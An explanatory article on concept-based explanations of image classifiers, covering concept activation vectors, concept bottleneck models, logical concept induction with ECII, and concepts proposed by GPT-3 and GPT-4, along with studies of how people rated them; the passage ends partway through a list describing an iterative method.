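# Explaining classifiers with concepts proposed by large language models, and how people judge them against concepts from other sources

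## What is a concept-based explanation, and where do its concepts come from?

A concept-based explanation describes how a classifier tells one category from another by naming things that people recognise, such as stripes for a zebra, bone spurs for severe arthritis, or a bread shelf for a bakery. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. Usually the input is a photograph and the output is a label such as "bakery". The program computes the label through a long series of operations on numbers, so a doctor or engineer who wants to know why it produced a particular label needs something more readable.

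Researchers have asked people for concepts, derived them by logic from a structured store of knowledge, and extracted recurring patterns from the classifier itself. More recently they have used large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, which can produce a list of concepts in seconds. A list that reads very well may not correspond to anything the classifier computes, and that correspondence is harder to test than how well the list reads.

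### Neurons, activations and heat maps

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which pass a photograph's pixel values through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results, applies a simple fixed function and outputs one number, its activation for that photograph. The neurons between the pixels and the final layer are called hidden neurons. The final layer outputs a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the network's labels are mostly correct. No one assigns meanings to the hidden neurons, so a layer of 2,000 neurons turns a photograph of a bakery into 2,000 unnamed numbers.

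Heat maps, also called saliency maps, were an early way to explain such a network. A heat map colours each pixel by its influence on the class score, typically measured by how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. On a photograph of a bakery, the colour may gather on a patch near the middle, and the viewer has to decide whether the loaves, the shelf under them or the price tags influenced the score. The map also explains the score for that photograph only.

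Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how well people read these maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, then ran each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty crowd workers rated from heat maps how much each of the two mattered to the network. Their ratings identified the right one 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

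That experiment was small and tested two heat-map methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found a more basic fault in some widely used methods. Their output depended on neither the network's weights nor its training data. A simple edge detector, which traces outlines without using a classifier, produced similar-looking pictures.

### Describing a classifier afterwards

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes between methods that use concepts to analyse a trained classifier and methods that use them in making predictions.

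The best-known tool for analysis after training is the concept activation vector, which Kim and colleagues introduced in the same paper. To find the vector for the concept "bread shelf", an analyst collects photographs that contain bread shelves (30 per concept were enough in one of their tests) and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a flat boundary, to tell the "bread shelf" activations from the random ones. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the "bread shelf" activations.

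The analyst can then check whether moving the layer's activations slightly in the bread-shelf direction raises the score for "bakery". This sensitivity is the directional derivative ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the layer's activations on photograph x, h is the function that turns those activations into the bakery score, and v is the vector. The summary score is the share of bakery photographs with positive sensitivity. Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a set chosen at random, so Kim and colleagues retrained the vector, typically 500 times against different random photographs, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5.

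This procedure tests a concept that somebody already has in mind. It does not propose one.

### Building the concepts in

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores a list of concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes it as f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into concept scores and f turns those scores into a prediction. In many such models, f is a weighted sum.

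Suppose a model uses three concepts to decide between "bakery" and "apartment building". A total above zero means bakery, and a total below zero means apartment building.

| Concept | Concept score | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bread shelf | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| cake counter | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| balcony | 0.3 | −3.0 | −0.9 |
| **Class score** | | | **1.2** |

The label is "bakery", and the standard logistic function converts the score of 1.2 into a probability of about 77%. The right-hand column explains that the label comes mostly from the bread shelf, while a hint of a balcony counts against it. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) ranked concepts by the same product of score and weight, and showed people the top five.

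Suppose a person looks at the photograph and finds that the "bread shelf" is a bookcase behind a window. She sets that score to 0, the total drops to −0.6, and the label changes to "apartment building" (the probability of "bakery" is now about 35%). Koh and colleagues see this kind of correction as a main advantage of the design. They tested it on knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck did little harm to performance. On the X-rays, their best versions had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network, and on the birds, the best version mislabelled 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for an ordinary network.

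The sum in the table is exact, but its meaning depends on whether the "bread shelf" score reflects the presence of bread shelves in the image. Koh and colleagues could train and check their concept scores against human annotations, but these are expensive and most applications lack them. The common substitute is a vision-language model, which scores how well a text matches an image.

CLIP is the standard model for scoring how well an image matches a concept written as text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts. One network turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training made the vectors of true image–text pairs point in more similar directions and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart.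 To score "bread shelf" on a new photograph, one computes both vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when they are more closely aligned. Several bottleneck designs use this cosine, or a variant of it, as the concept score. The cosine measures how well the text matches the whole picture, so a high score doesn't establish that the picture contains a shelf. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) also notes that CLIP sometimes gives high scores to images and texts that do not belong together.

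### Four sources for one pair of scenes

Both uses of concepts start from a list of concepts. *Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) compared three sources of such lists on 45 pairs of scenes. The pair used as an example here has eight photographs of bakeries and eight of apartment buildings. The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have tagged the objects in each image. Each source had to produce seven concepts that the bakery photographs have and the apartment photographs lack.

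People are the oldest source of concepts. Three raters looked at the photographs without seeing the tags or scene names. The final list included the concepts that all three mentioned, then those that two mentioned, with the remaining places filled at random from the rest. The concepts were bake, bakery, bread, indoor, product, store and woman. "Woman" is the odd one out, and is there because the photographs happened to have women in them. People can also supply concepts as annotations for a bottleneck model, or as example pictures for a concept activation vector. Apart from cost, the drawback is that people can only supply concepts that occur to them.

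Getting concepts from a knowledge base requires no raters once the knowledge base exists. Here it was a hierarchy of classes derived from Wikipedia, which a program called ECII searched using a fast form of logical reasoning. ECII took the hierarchy and the object tags of both sets of photographs, and ranked the classes by how well each fits the bakeries and excludes the apartment buildings. The top seven were basket, bread, cake, ceiling, floor, person and wall. All of these are things one could point to in the pictures, and none is equivalent to "bakery".

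Unsupervised discovery starts from the classifier. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that takes a trained classifier and a set of images of one class. ACE cuts each image into segments of several sizes, runs the segments through the network, groups those with similar activations, and scores each group's importance with the method of Kim and colleagues. The groups it returns have no names. Barua and colleagues did not run ACE, but for the bakery class it might return a group of loaves, a group of glass counter fronts and a group of tiled floor. It would not use the apartment photographs, since it works on one class at a time.

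A person or another program names the concepts after they are discovered, and the right name is not always obvious. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe groups in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. But discovery can find concepts that nobody would have listed. For a classifier's "basketball" class, the most important group was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images inspected contained a jersey. Newer work also discovers concepts before naming them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) extracts concepts with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a few active features at a time, then names them and builds a bottleneck model on top.

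Language models are another source of concepts. Barua and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same object tags that ECII had, but no photographs, with a written instruction to distinguish the two sets. It returned bakery shop, pastry display, bread shelf, indoor scene, cake counter, bread basket and food showcase, and on this pair the study's participants preferred its list to both of the others. For bottleneck models, researchers often give a language model little more than the name of a class and ask which concepts would help to identify it.

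Of these four sources, only discovery takes the classifier as an input. The raters, ECII and GPT-4 would have produced the same lists for any classifier, so their lists contain only candidate concepts, which still need to be tested against the classifier. In this study the classifier was a logistic regression, which used a simple weighted sum of the object tags and never processed the pixels.

### What people like and what the classifier computes

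Researchers judge explanations by several standards whose overlapping names cause confusion. Comprehensibility is how well people can understand and use an explanation. It is hard to measure directly, so studies often measure preference instead, meaning which of two explanations a person picks when shown both. Barua and colleagues, for example, asked participants which list better captured what one group of photographs had and the other lacked. This question was about the photographs and did not mention a classifier.

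Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and argue that confusing them is dangerous. Grounding is narrower and concerns whether a named concept is present in the input it is said to describe. In the invented example above, "bread shelf" was ungrounded because the photograph showed a bookcase, but the model's total did depend on the number with that label. A concept can also be present but unused, since a bakery photograph may contain a ceiling that plays no part in the classifier's output.

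An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts read explanations of a model that used race and gender among its inputs, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 10% of those whose explanation listed race and gender trusted it. Experts whose explanation left out both were very likely to trust the model, because the omission hid its use of them.

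Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can help people do a task without being faithful to the model. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. They say human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They are equally sceptical of models that are supposedly interpretable by design, a group that includes concept bottleneck models.

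The alternative is to change the model or its input and see how the output changes. Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important concepts from images that the network had classified correctly, and the network then misclassified more than 80% of those images. This is decent evidence that the concepts affected the network's classifications, though it cannot show that a person's name for a group of image fragments is the right one. There is also no single agreed test of whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a range of proxy measures that rest on different assumptions and can give different results across models and tasks. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

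## How are concepts derived from a knowledge base?

ECII uses concept induction, which applies logical reasoning to a knowledge base to derive a description that fits one set of examples and not another. For the bakery photographs, ECII's list named objects such as bread and wall, while the human raters' list included "bakery".

### Searching for a description

Concept induction starts from a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples and a knowledge base, which is a structured store of classes and the relations between them. For example, the positive examples could be photographs of bakeries and the negative ones photographs of apartment buildings. The knowledge base holds particular facts, such as "photograph 3 contains an object that is bread", and general ones, such as "bread is a kind of food". A program called a reasoner combines these to deduce new facts, such as that photograph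 3 contains food.

*Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (Sarker and Hitzler, 2018) defines a solution as a description S such that the knowledge base implies S(p) for every positive example p and does not imply S(q) for any negative example q. The program often finds no perfect solution and returns the descriptions that come closest.

These descriptions are written in description logic, a family of formal languages for classes and relations. It builds complex classes out of simple ones with "and" (⊓), "or" (⊔), "not" (¬) and "there is some" (∃). A description of photographs of domed buildings could be:

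Image ⊓ ∃contains.Building ⊓ ∃contains.Dome

This means "an image that contains a building and contains a dome". If the comparison photographs show houses without domes and dome tents without houses, neither "building" nor "dome" alone separates the two groups, but the combination does. Writing ∃contains.(Building ⊓ Dome) instead would require a single object that is both a building and a dome.

DL-Learner, an established program for concept induction, generates candidate descriptions and tests them. It might begin with "an image that contains something", refine that to "contains food" and then to "contains bread", keeping the candidates that best separate the examples. It calls the reasoner for every candidate, which is slow when the knowledge base is large. Sarker and Hitzler report that a single run on image data could easily take over two hours, and their application needed thousands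 of runs.

They wrote ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Individuals) to avoid this. ECII calls the reasoner once, at the start, to work out which classes every object belongs to. After that it only compares sets. It also considers far fewer descriptions. By default, it combines at most three classes at a time, keeps the 50 best combinations, and prefers the shorter of two that score equally. It therefore cannot find good descriptions outside this restricted range.

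How much this reduces accuracy depends on the data. On one set of ADE20K images, with 7,300 logical statements in the knowledge base, DL-Learner took 983 seconds on average and found descriptions that classified every example correctly. ECII took 20.8 seconds, and its descriptions classified 67% of examples correctly. On a larger set, Sarker and Hitzler stopped DL-Learner after 75 minutes, when its best description was "an image that contains something", with 37.5% accuracy. ECII reached 94% in 51 seconds. On some small problems ECII was slower and less accurate, so it is mainly useful for large knowledge bases.

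### From object tags to seven words

The knowledge base for the photographs joins the object tags of ADE20K, a dataset of more than 20,000 images, to a class hierarchy derived from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors file articles under categories, and categories under broader categories. In *Wikipedia Knowledge Graph for Explainable AI*, Sarker, Schwartz and colleagues turned each category into a class and each subcategory link into a subclass relation. They left out all other relations between classes.

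Some Wikipedia categories form loops. For example, "1949 establishments in Asia" is above "1949 establishments in India" and also below it. To break the loops, Sarker and colleagues started at Wikipedia's top category, worked down level by level, and discarded links that led back up. This left 1,860,342 classes. By their counts, subclass links fell by a third, from about 5.96 million to 3.97 million, though they describe the loss of information as minimal.

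According to Barua and colleagues, the program then matched each tag to a class with exactly the same spelling. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), which applies concept induction to neurons, used the same rule, matching the tag "door" to the class "door", for example. However, the bakery list may not have been made this way. Barua and colleagues reused ECII lists from an earlier study by Widmer, Sarker and colleagues, *Towards human-compatible XAI* (2023). Its 2022 preprint names a different tool, DBpedia Spotlight, which links words in a text to Wikipedia topics and does not need identical spelling.

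ECII then rates each class by its F1 score, and the seven highest-rated unique concepts become the explanation. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of photographs with the concept that belong to group A, and recall is the share of group A that has the concept.

In an invented example, group A contains photographs of eight bakeries and group B contains photographs of eight apartment buildings. "Bread" appears in seven bakery photographs and one apartment photograph, so its precision and recall are both 7/8 and its F1 score is 0.875. "Wall" appears in all eight bakery photographs and seven apartment photographs, so its recall is 1, its precision is 8/15, and its F1 score is about 0.70. The last column gives coverage, an alternative measure used in the neuron study. Coverage is the share of all 16 photographs that the concept assigns to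 the correct group.

| Concept | Group A (of 8) | Group B (of 8) | F1 | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| food | 8 | 2 | 0.889 | 0.875 |
| bread | 7 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| wall | 8 | 7 | 0.696 | 0.563 |
| cake | 4 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| window | 8 | 8 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| bakery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

"Window" appears in every photograph, so it does not help identify bakeries, yet it has the same F1 score as "cake", which appears only in bakeries. The F1 score does not count the negative photographs that a concept correctly leaves out, so it favours common concepts. This may be why ceiling, floor and wall were included in the real bakery list, which had seven places to fill.

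Coverage handles this case better but fails when the groups differ in size. Sarker and colleagues had ECII describe three outdoor warehouses against 52 indoor ones and reported an average coverage of 0.94. A description that matched none of the photographs would have scored 52/55, or 0.95.

By default, ECII also discards any class found in both groups before the search begins. In this example, it would discard "wall", and also "bread" because one apartment contains a loaf. The table assumes that the user has turned this setting off.

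### Why the list names objects and not the scene

"Bakery" scores zero in the table because no photograph has that tag. ADE20K records the type of scene separately from the objects, and ECII receives only the object tags.

The hierarchy lets ECII go beyond the tags. If one bakery has cakes but no bread, and one apartment has a bowl of fruit in the window, "food" covers all eight bakeries and two apartments, and scores slightly higher than "bread". But the hierarchy leads only from a class to a broader class. ECII can move from "bread" to "food" because bread is a kind of food. A person also infers a bakery from bread, without noticing the inference, but ECII can't because the hierarchy has no relation for where things are found.

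The same thing happened when ECII had to distinguish photographs of beauty salons from photographs of forest paths. It returned ceiling, floor, hair dryer, mirror, sink, swivel chair and wall. The human list also had mirror and sink, but added salon and business. The Widmer preprint describes ECII's lists as more abstract than the human ones, but neither example clearly shows this.

### How people judged the lists

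Widmer and colleagues tested whether such lists make sense to people. They compared lists from human raters, lists from ECII, and semi-random lists as a low baseline, using the same 45 pairs of scenes that Barua and colleagues later used. They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of 296. Participants chose between two lists at a time as explanations, which produced about 4,440 choices for each comparison between two kinds of list.

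- People preferred the human list to ECII's in 87% of choices (3,856 to 580).
- They preferred ECII's list to the semi-random one in 87% of choices (3,862 to 578).
- They preferred the human list to the semi-random one in 97% of choices (4,287 to 153).

So ECII's lists were about as far below the human lists as they were above the semi-random ones. The advantage over the semi-random lists is good evidence that concept induction picks up differences that people recognise, although partly random words are a weak baseline. The gap with the human lists is harder to interpret, because the human raters looked at the photographs while ECII had only the tags. Part of the gap may therefore come from this difference in information and not from logical reasoning. The human lists could also name the scene. The study did not separate these two effects.

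Widmer and colleagues showed participants only the concept names from the highest-rated description logic expressions, because they thought the full expressions too complex for non-specialists. "Building and dome" and "building or dome" would both appear as "building, dome." The results therefore concern the words that concept induction selects, not whether people would understand or want the combined descriptions that distinguish it from simpler methods.

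### Advantages and costs

The main claimed advantage of this approach is that anyone can inspect the reasoning. An analyst who doubts that "food" belongs in the list can trace it to the tags on particular photographs and to the statement that bread is a kind of food, then correct whichever is wrong. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) contrasts this with labels from vision-language models, which are themselves opaque.

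Being able to inspect how ECII arrived at the list is a real but limited advantage, because the list still contains only candidate concepts. The premises can also be poor. Wikipedia's editors often group categories by topic, so the hierarchy puts "building" under "engineering" and "currency" under "international trade". If ECII treats these links as subclass relations, it will deduce that a photograph of a building contains a piece of engineering and that a banknote is an instance of international trade.

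The other advantage is that the user can choose the vocabulary. Dalal and colleagues wanted to describe small patches of farm images. Most patches show little or nothing of the crop, so object tags would have been of little use. Instead, they took 338 measurements of each patch, including texture, edges and colour, sorted the values into ranges, and built a knowledge base from those. DL-Learner then searched it for descriptions of the patches that activate particular neurons. This shows that concept induction can work without object tags or Wikipedia. However, the vocabulary also limits what an explanation can include, so descriptions built from these measurements can't mention objects such as a leaf or a farm worker's boot.

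For ordinary photographs, the need for tags is probably ECII's largest practical drawback. Someone has to name the objects in every image, and ECII treats an object without a tag as absent. If the annotators overlook the bread in two of the eight bakeries, the score for "bread" drops even though the photographs and the classifier have not changed. An object detector could supply the tags, but that would bring back an opaque model at the first step. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) examined several other concept-based methods and found that their explanations depend heavily on which annotated dataset the analyst uses. ECII was not among them, but it takes all its information about the images from annotations, so it seems unlikely to be an exception.

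Even a correct tag is useful only if it is matched to the right class. Exact matching is very strict. When Sarker and colleagues used it to compare their Wikipedia hierarchy with two other knowledge bases, which had 4,558 and 1,183 classes, they found only 22 names common to all three. Some names differed by as little as "sport" and "sports". Names with the same spelling can also have different meanings. "Sound", one of the 22, is under bodies of water in one knowledge base and under consciousness and mind in the Wikipedia hierarchy.

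A larger hierarchy would help with missing classes but would not add the everyday knowledge that shelves of bread and a cake counter suggest a bakery. Barua and colleagues used GPT-4 because they expected a language model to contain that knowledge.

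## How are language models made to propose concepts?

Researchers differ in what they include in the prompt to a language model and in what they do with the concepts it proposes. The prompt may contain only a class name or, as in the study by Barua and colleagues, the object tags of two groups of photographs. A 2025 method trains a classifier on an initial list of concepts, checks which ones the classifier uses, and then asks the language model for replacements.

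### Asking with only a class name

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, "What are useful features for distinguishing a {category name} in a photo?" They also wrote the opening words of the answer so that GPT-3 would continue with a list. The list for "school bus" included a stop sign, and the lists for "shoe store" and "barber shop" both included a cash register.

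They use the list as it comes. CLIP scores each feature against the photograph, and the class score is the average:

s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) · Σ φ(d, x)

Here D(c) is the list of features for class c, |D(c)| is its length, and φ(d, x) is CLIP's score for feature d on photograph x. The method labels the photograph with the class that has the highest average score. Later papers call this method DCLIP. It needs no training and weights every feature on a list equally.

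CLIP usually classifies a photograph by comparing it with the class names alone. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the feature lists raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the size of CLIP (from 71.6% to 75.0% for one of the larger versions). On satellite images, the gain was up to 7 points.

CLIP receives each feature together with the class name, as in "hen, which has a beak". Menon and Vondrick include the name because many features are relative, and a mouse's long tail is shorter than an elephant's short one. But this makes the explanation harder to trust, since a high score for the phrase may come mostly from "hen". However, they also tested CLIP on two subjects that became known only after its training, the word game Wordle and the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. With the features from GPT-3, the ten best matches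 for each subject included every test photograph. With the names alone, CLIP found none of the Wordle pictures and 10% of the ship pictures. The test used only a handful of photographs, but in these two cases the features must have helped CLIP find them.

GPT-3 made some mistakes because it was given only a category's name. For "jackfruit" it listed taste and smell, which photographs can't show. For "Vespa" it described a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian, and asking about a "Vespa scooter" fixed the problem. It also sometimes repeated the same feature word for word. Menon and Vondrick expected better language models to repeat features less often, but even a better model could not determine from an ambiguous name alone which meaning the photographs show.

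Since the lists are plain text, people can also correct them. For "wedding", GPT-3 mostly described a groom in a tuxedo, and the classifier did poorly on weddings from other cultures. Menon and Vondrick added clothes such as the dashiki and the kimono by hand, and accuracy on those weddings rose significantly.

Oikarinen and colleagues published another early method in 2023, the label-free concept bottleneck model. It uses concepts from GPT-3 to turn an existing network into a concept bottleneck model without human annotations. According to Barua and colleagues, the prompt to GPT-3 contains a few worked examples, and a numerical filter then removes unsuitable concepts.

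### Choosing among hundreds of sentences

In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) present LaBo, a method that collects far more text than it needs and discards most of it. They asked GPT-3 to describe what each class looks like, and then its appearance, colour, pattern and shape, until they had 500 sentences per class. This took about five minutes and cost about $0.20 per class.

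The sentences are too long to serve as concepts, so a second, smaller language model splits them up. Yang and colleagues trained it on 500 sentences they split by hand. It should extract "brown" and "white chest" from "The hen is brown and has a white chest".

Next, LaBo removes class names. If "orange dahlia" is a class, "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" becomes "leaves of the flower are long and narrow". LaBo deletes "a cake made of carrot" when "carrot cake" is a class, because the phrase contains every word of the name. Without this step, the explanation could amount to saying that the picture shows a carrot cake because it looks like one. The check only compares words, so it misses synonyms of the class name.

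LaBo then selects a fixed number of concepts for each class, 50 by default. From the set S of candidates for a class, it looks for the subset C with the highest value of

F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(s, c)

The first sum runs over the concepts c in C and measures discriminability, or how well each concept singles out a few classes. The second sum adds up the similarity φ between each candidate s in S and the closest concept in C, so it measures how well the chosen concepts cover everything GPT-3 wrote. The weights α and β balance the two sums, and Yang and colleagues tuned them for each dataset.

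To find D(c), LaBo averages CLIP's scores for the concept over the training images of each class, then divides by the total so that the averages add up to 1. Calling these shares p(y|c), the formula is

D(c) = Σ p(y|c) · log p(y|c)

summed over all classes y. This is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. D(c) is highest (closest to zero) when one class has nearly the whole share.

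The table gives an invented example with three classes and four candidates for "bakery". The last column shows the coverage that each remaining candidate would add after LaBo has chosen "bread shelf".

| Candidate | Bakery | Apartment building | Forest path | D(c) | Added coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bread shelf | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.64 | (chosen) |
| loaves on a shelf | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.68 | 0.05 |
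| glass counter | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| large windows | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1.10 | 0.80 |

With α and β both equal to 1, "glass counter" comes next because it has the highest total, −0.10. "Large windows" gets −0.30 because it fits every class about equally well. "Loaves on a shelf" gets −0.63 because it adds almost nothing to "bread shelf". LaBo adds the best remaining concept at each step like this because trying every possible subset would take far too long.

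This formula doesn't account for which classes a concept singles out. D(c) is high whenever there are only a few, so a phrase that GPT-3 wrote about bakeries would score high even if it fit only the forest paths.

### From a list of phrases to a classifier

LaBo then builds a classifier that uses its list of phrases. CLIP scores every photograph against every phrase. With 50 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each photograph gets 50,000 scores. A linear layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the concept scores, as in the bakery example. Only the weights of this layer need training.

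Unlike that example, LaBo forces all weights to be positive, so a balcony can't count against "bakery" and can only count in favour of some other class. It also starts training with higher weights between each class and the concepts that GPT-3 wrote about it.

Training can change that preference. In Yang and colleagues' list for a set of very small photographs, the three most heavily weighted concepts for "horse" are "tail is long and flowing", "soft muzzle" and "large bed in the back for carrying cargo". The first two describe horses, but GPT-3 presumably wrote the third about trucks.

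Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors without named concepts. They used 11 datasets, including birds, food, aircraft, skin lesions and human actions. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy and the probe 51.7%. With all the training images, LaBo averaged 85.7% and the probe 87.4%. So GPT-3's knowledge of the classes helps a lot when there are few training images, and restricting the classifier to named concepts lowers accuracy only slightly when there are many.

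With enough training data, the linear layer seems able to work with almost any list of concepts, so LaBo's accuracy is not evidence that its concepts are good. On ImageNet with all the training images, LaBo reached 84.0% with concepts from either the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, or the smallest, which has 2.7 billion. It reached about the same accuracy with phrases taken from Wikipedia or from the definitions in WordNet, a lexical database. Choosing concepts at random from GPT-3's candidates, instead of selecting them carefully, lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points across the 11 datasets. These differences are larger with one training image per class, where concepts from the smallest GPT-3 gave 43.1% on ImageNet and those from the largest gave 51.1%.

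### How people rated LaBo's concepts

Yang and colleagues could not settle the question from accuracy, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate the concepts. They took the five most heavily weighted concepts for each of 20 classes in each dataset, or 100 concepts per dataset. Three workers rated each concept.

The raters saw a phrase and a set of images, and selected the images that the phrase described. For factuality, the images were ten examples of the class, so the measure is the share of those examples that fit the concept. For groundability, they were the ten images in the dataset that CLIP scored highest for the phrase, so the measure shows whether images with high CLIP scores for "striped fur" have what a person would call striped fur. Raters could also mark a phrase as not visual, nonsensical, or containing unfamiliar words, and a concept counted as invalid if at least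 two of the three raters agreed.

The table gives averages over all 11 datasets. The third column is for concepts chosen at random from GPT-3's candidates, and the fourth is for a version whose weights start at random values.

| Measure | LaBo | Random concepts | Random starting weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% | 14.1% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% | 20.2% |
| Not visual | 4.8% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
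| Nonsensical | 8.0% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Unknown words | 10.2% | 10.5% | 10.7% |

For LaBo, the three invalid categories add up to 23%, so raters could make sense of roughly three quarters of the concepts. One of the top concepts for the Barbeton daisy, "Named after the city of Barberton", is true, but no photograph could show it.

The results on the other two measures are much worse. Yang and colleagues describe the concepts as largely factual, yet raters found that a concept fitted only 24% of the photographs of its class on average. Some mismatch is expected, because a badger's short legs, for example, may be hidden in the grass. Hidden features don't explain the low groundability, since raters accepted on average fewer than two of the ten images that CLIP matched most closely to a phrase. A high concept score in LaBo is therefore weak evidence that the named thing is in the picture.

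On nine of the ten datasets other than ImageNet, randomly selected concepts were more groundable than the ones LaBo chose. Yang and colleagues suggest that LaBo's selection formula favours specific, composite phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images. The raters also found some small images hard to see, and pairs of raters agreed only about 70% of the time, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

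On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues added two baselines of human-written text, WordNet definitions and Wikipedia sentences. LaBo's concepts scored significantly higher than both on factuality and groundability, and raters marked fewer of them as invalid. This favours GPT-3, but people wrote the definitions and articles to inform readers, without being asked what to look for in a photograph, and LaBo's pipeline then cut the text into phrases.

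### Describing the difference between two groups

A class name doesn't help when the groups have no name, or when the question is how two particular sets of photographs differ. In their 2024 study, Barua and colleagues prompted GPT-4 without class names. They listed the object tags of group A and group B, asked for the top seven concepts that distinguish the groups, and then listed all the tags again. They repeated the tags because the lists were long and repetition seemed to help GPT-4 keep track of them.

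They asked for general concepts or classes of object, at about the level of the classes in the middle of ECII's hierarchy. "Food" is closer to this level than "baguette" or "physical thing". This makes the lists easier to compare with ECII's and makes GPT-4 less likely to simply copy the tags.

Barua and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.5. A language model assigns a score to every possible next word, divides the scores by the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. If there are only two possible words, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Barua and colleagues wanted consistent answers but kept the temperature above 0 because they hoped for some creative ones when the two scenes contain similar objects.

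For photographs of supermarkets compared with restaurants, GPT-4 returned supermarket, grocery store, shopping centre, retail store, cash register, shopping cart and produce section. It had inferred the scene from the objects, which ECII can't do. But the list is rather repetitive as an explanation, because the first four concepts are nearly synonyms. LaBo's filter would have removed "supermarket" for repeating the class name.

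Barua and colleagues did not filter GPT-4's concepts, so irrelevant ones stayed in the lists. For a beauty salon compared with a forest path, GPT-4 returned interior decor, furniture, lighting fixtures, home appliances, building structures, personal care items and public transport, the last of which is not found in a beauty salon. They suspect that the tags, which included "streetcar", "tram" and "trolley car" alongside "swivel chair" and "armchair", misled the model, and that asking for exactly seven concepts made it fill the list with weak ones. Participants preferred ECII's plainer list of salon objects in 66 of 88 choices, although they preferred GPT-4's lists across all 45 pairs of scenes combined.

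The prompt would be easy to improve. A second step could compare each concept with the tags of every photograph and drop concepts that fit few photographs in group A or many in group B. Barua and colleagues propose asking for fewer concepts, or for simple object names, and using a vision model to identify the objects. Many current language models accept images directly, so researchers could now leave out the tags. That would remove errors that come from the tags but make it harder to trace where a concept came from.

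### Revising the list after training a classifier

The methods described so far ask the language model once. If its concepts turn out to be useless for the photographs at hand, nothing goes back to the model. Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a program that does go back. It uses GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and works in rounds:

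1. The program asks GPT-4o which visual features help to distinguish a class from others of its kind, such as a cardinal from other birds. From the answers it selects about as many concepts as there are classes.
2. It trains a concept bottleneck model on a small number of images.
3. It checks, on other images, which concepts raise the score of which classes. It deletes any concept that raises none. If two concepts raise the same classes by nearly the same amounts, it deletes the weaker one.
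4. It looks for classes that have no concepts left or that share exactly the same concepts with another class. For these it returns to GPT-4o and asks again, including the deleted concepts in the request so that they do not reappear.

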